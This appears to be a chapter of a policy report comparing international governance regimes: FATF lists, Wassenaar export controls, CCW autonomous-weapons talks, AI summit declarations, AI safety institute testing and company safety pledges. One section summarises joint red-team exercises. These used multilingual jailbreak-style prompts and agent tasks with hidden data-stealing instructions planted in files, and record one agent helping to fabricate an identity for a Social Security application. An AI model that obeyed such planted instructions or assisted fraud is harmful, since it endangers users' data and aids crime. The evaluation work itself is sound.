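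The FATF can place countries with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. It describes countries on the "grey list" as having committed to fix their problems within an agreed time and being under increased monitoring. In June 2026 the members added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). In October they removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Vietnam stayed on the list, and the FATF put it on notice for slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

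The FATF has three countries on its "black list". It calls on governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, and to apply extra checks to dealings with Myanmar.

### Whether listing changes laws

*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) compared countries on the FATF's list with others and found that listing made a country more likely to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF recommends.

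In Morse's explanation, banks do most of the punishing. The list gives them a credible signal that a country is risky, so they examine its transactions more closely, charge more or stop dealing with its banks. The listed country's banks and their customers then press their government to change the law. Morse expects this to work when the organisation that issues the list is a credible judge and the listed countries compete for foreign capital.

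After the October changes to the FATF's lists, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit said that American banks should consider the FATF's position when reviewing their procedures (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

The timing of some laws fits her finding. In 2001 the UN Security Council passed a binding resolution ordering every state to criminalise terrorist financing. More than ten years later, Indonesia, Thailand and Turkey still lacked laws that satisfied the FATF. By February 2012 the FATF had put all three in a harsher category for countries making too little progress, where Turkey had been since 2011. All three parliaments had passed new laws by February 2013. The FATF is a non-binding body, but its public list and deadline apparently achieved what the binding resolution had not.

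It is less certain that banks supplied the pressure. The FATF had also threatened to suspend Turkey's membership, a penalty that other governments would impose. Listing also comes with an action plan and offers of technical help, which might help a country pass a law sooner even if no bank reacted.

*FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, a 2021 working paper by Case-Ruchala and Nance, cast doubt on the market explanation, as had some earlier research. But a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. This very large effect may partly reflect other causes, because countries often get listed when they have other troubles that also deter investors.

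The market explanation could hold even if the average loss of capital turned out to be small, because a finance minister who expects banks to leave may change the law before they do. The data would then show little sign of the threat, which makes the explanation hard to refute and is therefore also a weakness. There is considerably better evidence that listing changes laws than there is about why it does.

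### Laws, crimes and who makes the rules

New laws may not reduce crime. In 2022 the FATF reported that the share of countries complying with its recommendations had risen from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent, but ratings for how well their systems worked remained much lower. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized well under 1 percent of it. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much has changed since, because launderers conceal their transactions.

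The FATF's defenders can reply that prosecutors need a law before they can use it, and that newer evaluations check for convictions and seizures. This is a fair answer to the charge that the FATF ignores results, but it does not show that the results are good.

Another complaint is that a few rich countries write rules for everyone else. The FATF began with 16 members, most of them Western, and the Basel Committee did not admit China, India or Brazil until 2009. Both bodies have since widened their membership, and both also criticize rich countries. The Basel Committee gave the EU one of its worst grades, and the FATF has put its own members Turkey and South Africa on the grey list.

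The consequences are still unequal. In 2016 the FATF's evaluators gave the United States their lowest grade for transparency about who owns companies. Its other grades were mostly good enough to keep it off the list, but even if it had been listed, banks around the world would have been unlikely to cut back their business with New York. In 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from a new duty to report their owners. A small country that depends on a few foreign banks cannot treat an evaluation so casually. Market penalties are strongest against those who need the market most, and they can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In 2013 Barclays, fearing money laundering, moved to close the accounts of companies that Somalis abroad used to send money home.

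There are also good reasons to keep the standards soft. Beekarry, a legal scholar, argues that international regulation has to be flexible because criminals keep finding new methods. In 2019 the FATF set detailed rules for cryptocurrency businesses without waiting for any parliament to ratify a treaty. By contrast, the stronger version of Convention 108, the data protection treaty, still lacked enough ratifications seven years after governments agreed on it.

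### Precise rules, published reviews and a cost for staying outside

The Basel Committee and the FATF combine precise rules with published assessments by foreign experts, a combination most soft forums lack. The rules are precise enough for an outsider to tell whether a country has followed them. A risk weight of 76 percent where the standard says 100 is indisputably a deviation, whereas governments argue over whether hackers waiting inside a power company's network have breached a UN norm. In APEC, there is no comparable outside grading of alignment with appliance standards, because members calculate their own.

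A government that ignored Basel would also make it harder for its own banks to do business abroad, and they would complain to it. European law lets banks hold less capital against loans to a foreign bank if the Commission considers supervision in that bank's home country equivalent to the EU's. The United States looks at how well a foreign bank's home country supervises it before letting the bank open a branch.

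The FATF's lists get much of their force from binding law in large markets. Banks take the lists seriously partly because American authorities can punish them severely for handling dirty money. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion over failures that had let Mexican drug cartels launder money through it. Without the risk of such penalties, a bank would have much less reason to turn away a profitable customer because of a FATF list. An AI version of the FATF would need companies with a similar reason to avoid those who break the rules.

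## Weapons and dual-use exports: consensus among military rivals

Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and sensitive technologies should need an export licence. Either can still block any addition to the group's lists, even after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Military rivals have fewer losses in common than members of the Basel Committee, who compete for banking business but all lose if a large bank collapses. One rival may welcome a rule mainly because it hurts the other.

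### Control lists and national licences

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western countries had kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. COCOM's 17 members began negotiating a successor in November 1993, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, and the new group started work in 1996 with Russia as a member. Each government now makes its own licensing decisions, whereas any COCOM member could veto another's exports.

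The members maintain one list of weapons and another of dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Suppose a German firm wants to export a machine tool accurate enough to shape missile parts. If the tool's accuracy exceeds the threshold in the dual-use list, the firm needs a licence, because the European Union has copied the list into a regulation. German officials then assess the buyer and decide whether to grant the licence. Other members cannot overrule them, though members tell one another about some of the sales they refuse.

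Export control is a cooperation problem, since any exporter can profit by selling what the others have refused to sell. Anyone can check whether a country's published control list matches the Wassenaar Arrangement's, but licensing decisions are much harder to see.

The lists have spread well beyond the membership. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* names Taiwan, Singapore and Israel as non-members with similar controls. The members can also correct mistakes. In 2013 they added software for breaking into computers. Security researchers objected that the wording covered tools they used to find and report flaws, and the members narrowed the wording in 2017. The effect on sales is unknown. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict controls and that nearly 150 others have weak oversight.

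### Russia's veto and the controls outside Wassenaar

After the invasion, the United States, the EU and their partners restricted trade with Russia. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI notes that these governments based their lists of banned goods partly on the lists of Wassenaar and similar export-control groups. This gave Russia a strong reason to object to new items, since anything it approved might soon be on a sanctions list.

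SIPRI reported in June 2026 that Russia has vetoed additions to the control list, and several major proposals have failed since 2022. The process was already slow, and CSIS says a new technology can take up to three years to reach the list. The other members cannot expel Russia because they have no procedure for it and the decision would need Russia's consent.

During 2024, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and others went ahead without Wassenaar and introduced national controls on quantum computers, advanced chips or chipmaking machines. In September the United States created a licence exception for countries with equivalent controls. For example, if Japan controls exports of a certain quantum computer as strictly as the United States does, an American firm can sell one there without applying for an individual licence. Eleven countries had adopted or announced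 such controls by then, although not every country qualified for all 24 technologies. Wassenaar never offered governments this kind of reward for matching American rules.

In 2025 the European Commission added quantum computers and other technologies to the EU's common list. Holland High Tech (2025), citing the *Financial Times*, described this as the Commission's first such step without international consensus since the invasion.

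Russia's veto did limited damage because Wassenaar controls had always taken effect through national law, so governments could still adopt the controls they wanted. But they lost uniformity. The main Finnish employers' association complained of mismatched unilateral decisions, and a product that one EU country controlled could move freely to another with weaker rules. Wassenaar also remained a useful place to talk, and SIPRI credits it with hosting discussions of controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing that governments later adopted on their own.

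Whether the willing countries will stay together is less certain. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings, and the United States has since used export controls as leverage in trade talks with China. Even before then, US limits on selling advanced chips to China, which matter most for frontier AI, often went beyond the Wassenaar lists. China is not a member. It applied in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members were worried about China's exports.

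### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

In the talks on autonomous weapons, states have no national licensing system to rely on, and their main aim is to produce a text. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It has separate protocols for different kinds of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before anyone had used them in war, and supporters of a new protocol see it as a precedent.

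The CCW is binding, but its parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new protocol or even negotiations on one. In 2013 they agreed to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal expert group took over in 2017.

The group's first substantial product was a set of eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019. Under these principles, international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies fully to these weapons. Humans remain responsible for using them, within a responsible chain of command, and the interaction between people and machines should keep their use lawful. States should review the legality of new weapons, protect them from hackers and terrorists, and assess risks during design and testing. They should also consider whether the technology could help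 armed forces obey the law, avoid treating the machines as if they were human, and protect peaceful uses of the technology. The parties also agreed that the CCW is an appropriate place for the discussion.

None of the eleven principles prohibits a weapon. Most repeat duties states already had, so a government could endorse them all without changing its plans.

In 2023 the parties told the experts to draft "elements" of an instrument by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group's understanding, set out in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was that nothing was agreed until everything was, so a state could accept a paragraph one year and withdraw its support the next. In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more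 than 70.

The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. Under them, states should limit the targets, duration and area of an attack, and be able to stop a weapon where feasible. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports the Red Cross's criticism that the experts had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict would have been a real restriction. It had wide support but did not make it into the final text because there was no consensus.

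### The night of 21 November

The CCW's review conference in Geneva that November had to decide what the experts would do next. The United States argued for a non-binding text, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee handling the issue, suggested two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

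| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| The seven countries | A binding protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A binding protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | An instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 days a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final hours. The newsletter's publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so the account is hardly neutral, but it shows how the drafts changed. A majority had backed a protocol early in the week. By Friday night its supporters were offering an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an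 instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", though she admitted that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The hopeful reading has some basis, because the experts previously had to write elements of an instrument and now have to write the instrument itself. Their 2028 report must also recommend whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

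Critics see another two years of delay while armies develop the weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate" mandate to negotiate, and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International accused governments of putting the problem off again. The critics have the better case on a treaty, because the expert group must adopt its report by consensus. A recommendation for a binding protocol therefore needs the consent of Russia and the United States, and neither gave any sign in November of wanting one. A non-binding text by 2028 looks much more likely.

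Three weeks earlier, the same dispute had come to a vote in a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough. The committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

### Declarations for whoever will sign

The United States had been promoting a different route for military AI, and in February 2023 it presented a political declaration at the summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague. Breaking Defense (2023) described the declaration as a set of non-binding practices based on Pentagon policy, and reported the American view that it was too early to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The promises made by endorsing states include testing military AI thoroughly, training the people who use it and being able to switch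 off systems that behave in unintended ways.

By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not. Since the text followed existing Pentagon policy, American compliance is weak evidence that it had any effect. It might have had more effect in countries without such a policy, but it doesn't require states to report what they have changed, and nobody inspects them.

The REAIM summits produced texts of their own, which any government attending could endorse or decline.

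| Summit | Text | Endorsing countries | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to action | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The Spanish summit's text contained 20 principles on matters such as human responsibility for weapons, risk assessments and testing. It was no more binding than the earlier texts, but it was more detailed, which made some governments uncomfortable. The change of government in the United States since Seoul may also have contributed to the drop. The United States had already refused to sign the statement of the civilian AI summit in Paris. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict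 themselves while adversaries moved ahead.

Nine months after declining the REAIM text, the United States told the CCW that a non-binding text was the best option. The positions are compatible, since the CCW text would cover a narrower subject and the United States could help write it. But they give treaty supporters reason to doubt that dropping the demand for binding rules would be enough to win American agreement.

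### Vetoes and empty chairs

Suppose five states are discussing limits on a weapon, scored from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a total ban). The strictest limits they would accept are 9, 8, 8, 3 and 1. If all five must agree, the limit cannot exceed 1. If the text sets the limit at 8 and each state may choose whether to sign, three states sign and the other two don't change what they do.

The open text's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the two states that stayed out may have most of the weapons. The three signatories may also have been willing to accept 8 only if their rivals did the same. Once the rivals refuse, the signatories' own limits may fall to 3 or 4. This is the racing game again, and it is one reason some governments prefer consensus. Japan said in 2024 that it wanted "effective rules" agreed with all the states that have advanced technology. A treaty without those states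 would restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours'.

A veto also limits other states more than a refusal to sign does. No CCW protocol could have bound Russia without its consent, so Russia could have kept its freedom of action without blocking negotiations. By blocking them, it stopped 128 parties from using the CCW to make rules for those that wanted them. Russia may have expected a treaty to make its weapons harder to defend politically even if it never joined.

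Refusals to sign are at least easy to see, because anyone can compare the list of countries at A Coruña with the list of endorsers. A consensus text is attributed to every participant, including those that weakened it during negotiations. The Geneva conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure, but 日本時事新聞 notes that the official report does not say who objected.

States that want a treaty can negotiate one outside the CCW. They did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. More than 160 states joined the landmine treaty, which led to the destruction of tens of millions of stockpiled mines. In 2025, however, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving it. All five border Russia, which had never joined, and they cited the threat from it.

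## AI summits: what governments agreed from Bletchley to New Delhi and after

The civilian AI summits have worked much like the military ones. The host drafts a text, officials negotiate it in the weeks before the meeting, and each government then decides whether to endorse it. No government can veto the text, but a host that wants both the United States and China to endorse it needs wording both will accept. Between November 2023 and February 2026, the number of endorsing countries grew from 28 to 87, and the promises became vaguer, though not steadily.

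### Four summits and five texts

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In the declaration of the AI Safety Summit (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The governments resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective" policies, which left each country to choose its own. They also agreed to meet again in 2024, which was the only commitment with a date.

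A smaller group, which did not include China, met on the second day to discuss safety testing with AI companies. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, along with firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the next summit in May 2024. The same ten countries and the EU issued its leaders' text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024), in which they welcomed an annexed statement of their ambition to develop an international network for the science of AI safety. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer, more technical text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China, Brazil and Ireland had joined at Bletchley but did not join this statement.

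The ministers named two kinds of severe risk. A model might give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit.

The Paris summit took place in February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, including China, endorsed the statement of the AI Action Summit (2025), as did the EU and the African Union's commission. Most of the statement concerns access to AI, jobs, energy use and market concentration. The governments promised to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the United Nations, which UN members had already agreed to do in September 2024. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the summit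 had sidelined discussion of AI's risks.

The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security.

Both countries came back a year later in New Delhi. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) has the support of 87 countries, including Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, as well as the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The governments "take note" of several voluntary projects, such as the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for spreading successful uses of AI from one region to another. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete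 commitments in the declaration, which is a fair reading.

| Text | Countries | Notable absences | Most specific promise | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Russia | Meet again | 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 and the EU | China, India | Develop a network for AI safety science | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | China, Brazil | Develop proposals on risk thresholds | Before the Paris summit |
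| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 and the EU | United States, United Kingdom | Start a UN panel and dialogue | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 87 and the EU | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye | None | None |

None of the five texts includes a measure of success. The closest they come to a reporting duty is in the annex to the Seoul Declaration, where governments say they intend to "report progress". On refrigerator standards, APEC asks more of its members by having them grade their own alignment.

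### Comparing the wording

Counting words is a crude way to compare texts, but the differences here are large. The first column below includes "risks" and "risk-based".

| Text | "Risk" | "Threshold" | "Voluntary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Seoul (ministers) | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| New Delhi | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The Paris and New Delhi texts are shorter, but not by enough to explain the change. The Paris text mentions risk only once, in relation to the integrity of information. The verbs also changed. Governments "resolve" to do things at Bletchley, and "plan" or "intend" to do them in Seoul. In New Delhi they "take note" six times, and taking note of a voluntary project does not commit a government to joining it.

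On Abbott and colleagues' scales, the summit commitments were low in obligation throughout, while their precision rose from Bletchley to Seoul and then fell. The commitments weakened after Seoul, whereas Chayes and Chayes would expect modest promises to grow stronger.

The larger number of countries can't by itself explain why the Bletchley warning about catastrophic harm is missing from the New Delhi text. A text that 87 governments can accept will usually be less demanding than one written for 28. But 26 of the 28 countries at Bletchley also endorsed the New Delhi text, and they had agreed to the warning in 2023, China and the United States among them.

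The hosts' priorities explain part of it. France wanted to talk about investment and public-interest AI, while India, the first developing country to host, wanted to talk about access and growth. The United States also changed its position after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The New Delhi text omits several things in the Paris text, including human rights, gender equality and the UN's panel and dialogue. Elsewhere, American officials were objecting to UN involvement, so the omissions may have made it easier for the United States to sign. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its complaint about Paris, because the New Delhi text is no clearer on global governance and mentions security only in general terms.

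Any bargaining was over before the leaders arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials circulated in Brussels on 10 February, eight days before the summit dates given in the final text, and the wording of the two is almost identical. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU members approved the Paris statement four days before that summit opened.

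Developing countries had little say at Bletchley, and a broader summit gives them more. When the United States and China both attend, officials who might otherwise not meet stay in contact. These benefits come from holding the meeting, so they would have been available with a stronger text than the broad one adopted, or with no text at all.

### What became of the thresholds

To agree on a threshold for biological weapons, for example, governments would have to name a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice grow a virus. They would then have to choose a test for it, decide what result counts as severe, and settle what a developer must do when a model reaches that level. The ministers in Seoul began naming dangerous capabilities and planned to work on where the risk becomes severe, but they didn't promise to agree on what developers must do at that point.

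The Paris summit was the deadline, but neither its statement nor the New Delhi text mentions thresholds. In the Paris statement, governments only "note the voluntary commitments" from Bletchley and Seoul. The OECD consulted the public on risk thresholds for advanced AI in the summer of 2024, but this did not lead governments to adopt shared ones. Companies had separately pledged in Seoul that each would set its own thresholds.

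Strictly speaking, nobody broke a promise, because the ministers had planned to collaborate "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration", which a government could do without ever producing a proposal.

In the same Seoul statement, the ministers used even weaker wording for another item with the same deadline. They said they would "look forward to" the final version of an international scientific report on AI safety before the Paris summit. The report came out on 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit.

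So the strength of the wording doesn't explain which of the two got done. The report had a chair, a paid staff and a publication date, whereas the ministers had not put anyone in charge of the thresholds. A government also loses little when scientists publish a summary of the evidence, but a shared threshold might one day stop its leading company from releasing a model while a rival went ahead. China, the most important rival, had not joined the promise. These are the incentives of the racing game. The change of government in Washington three weeks before the Paris summit probably mattered as well, and we can't tell from a single case which of these reasons was decisive.

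### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley commissioned what is now called the International AI Safety Report, which came out on time. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, chairs it. About a hundred experts contribute, about 30 governments nominate advisers, and Britain provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026.

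The report summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well the available safeguards work. It does not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support the same document, but also means that a government can accept every finding and do nothing. In Seoul the leaders intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies "where appropriate", but nobody has measured whether they have. The report would probably not exist without the summits, but most of the promises in the summit texts cannot be credited with a comparable result.

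### The institutes and their joint tests

The network leaders envisaged in Seoul began work six months later. Government institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to found the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership has not changed since, and China is not a member.

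The institutes' main joint work has been testing models. Britain, Singapore and the United States led a small pilot in 2024, and Singapore then led a larger multilingual exercise. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the larger exercise. The institutes gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. Some prompts asked for help with crimes or for private information, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Human annotators judged the answers.

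Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages, scoring within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Protection against trick prompts was weakest. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, a model would give a warning and then supply part of the harmful answer.

The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, in which Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and Britain led those on hacking. In Singapore's part, two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. An agent might receive an openly criminal request, or a harmless one involving a file with a hidden instruction to steal the user's data. It passed if it refused the criminal request or ignored the hidden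 instruction.

One agent agreed to invent an identity and apply for a Social Security number, adding that it was "crucial to use such simulations responsibly". On average, one model passed 46 percent of its tasks and the other 23 percent. These low scores partly reflect incompetence, because an agent also failed if it refused or bungled certain harmless tasks. Each model was run only once in each language.

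The exercise was more informative about testing methods, which were its main purpose. Other AI models also graded the agents. They disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the model and language, and were usually too lenient. In the hacking tests, faults in the test environment appeared in 13 to 40 percent of the failed attempts, so a careless evaluator could wrongly conclude that a model was harmless when a tool was broken.

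The exercises produced useful lessons but put no pressure on developers. The language report lists its two models but not which score each received, and the agent report doesn't name its models. The Basel Committee and the FATF get much of their influence from publishing grades with names attached. The institutes have also tested models that were already available, so no company had to wait for their results before releasing a model.

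*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines who did what in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but there is no record of Kenyan staff running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canadian staff doing so either, so national income can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have preferred to specialise. The automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Telugu and Hindi are spoken in India, which has no institute in the network. APEC's regulators would not take other countries' results on trust even for products as simple as kettles, but a country in Kenya's position would have to do so for AI models.

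Neither of the two later reports lists the United States among the participants, although it remains a member of the network. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain is its coordinator. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a response to the members' priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain and the United States had removed the word from the names of their own institutes earlier that year.

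The new name describes the work accurately. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first joint guidance, which the network completed around a meeting in Seoul. The guidance is for independent evaluators and covers how to choose benchmarks, get a model to perform at its best, keep results comparable and record what happened. Agreeing on common methods is a coordination problem, and the members have made steady progress on it. The guidance doesn't address the separate question of what a government should do when a model gets an alarming result.

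### The United Nations and the American-Chinese split

The UN track is open to every country. In August 2025, the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote. The Panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. It must summarise existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may not cover military uses. The Panel does much the same job as Bengio's group, which is under a similar ban on telling governments what to do, but its members are chosen from a broader pool.

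The first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, with 163 delegations. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported several thousand attendees from more than 170 countries. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister speaking for about 40 governments, called for AI governance centred on human rights and warned about arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. Under the Assembly's mandate, the co-chairs summarise the discussion, and governments do not negotiate commitments. The Dialogue has wider participation than any AI summit so far, but it is even less able to produce commitments.

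The United States has opposed much of this. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American officials have said they reject global governance of AI by international bodies. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and has also proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, argues for a UN-centred system. It argues that national rules cannot contain risks that cross borders, and that competing national approaches are already fragmenting the response.

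The two leading AI powers mostly put their effort into different forums. Of the two, only the United States belongs to the testing network and signed in Seoul, while only China signed in Paris. The Bletchley and New Delhi texts are the only ones both signed. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) refers to the same problem in its title. For threshold commitments, having both countries sign matters more than how many smaller countries do, because a limit that applies to only one of the two gives the other a reason to race.

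### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to La Télé, the Swiss want to involve developing countries and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses. Rösti has said governance must be "operational". Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency the same year to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

*Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (ICTjournal, 2026) reports that the Swiss government has set aside nearly 6 million francs for the summit and chosen Fabiola Gianotti to carry out its plans. Gianotti used to run CERN, the particle physics laboratory outside Geneva, where scientists from rival countries have shared equipment and published their results for decades. CERN's member states support this work through a treaty signed in 1953 that obliges them to fund it, rather than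 through a declaration.

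## Company safety pledges: what was promised and what was done

In May 2024, while ministers in Seoul were planning to develop proposals on shared risk thresholds, sixteen AI companies promised to set their own. The companies went further than the governments by also saying what they would do when a model reached a threshold. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Samsung, the French developer Mistral AI and China's Zhipu.ai. Two Chinese companies, 01.AI and MiniMax, and two American ones, Magic and NVIDIA, joined later.

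At the earlier Bletchley summit, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. But by the end of the year, the British and American institutes had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

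### What the companies promised in Seoul

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the companies' eight numbered promises. Each signatory agreed to assess a frontier model's risks before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It also agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how it chose those thresholds. If it could not keep the risks below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. It would publish all this in a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025.

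Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can guide someone with a basic science degree through making a known biological weapon, and tests suggest that its new model can. The company adds filters that block such requests, protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, and tests again. If the testers still get the dangerous help, the company has to withhold the model, even if a rival is about to release a similar one.

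This is fairly precise about procedure, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has reached them. The signatories also agreed that their approaches to all eight promises "may evolve", provided they explain the changes publicly. A company could therefore argue that it had kept to the Seoul text even after dropping its promise to halt, as long as it gave reasons.

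### Who published a framework

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve had signed in Seoul or joined later. The last three columns of the table below show which elements METR found in the versions current in December 2025.

| Company | First published | Risk thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
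|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | June 2024 | No | Yes | No |
| Magic | July 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta, Microsoft, G42 | Early 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon, xAI | Early 2025 | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Early 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Early 2025 | No | No | No |

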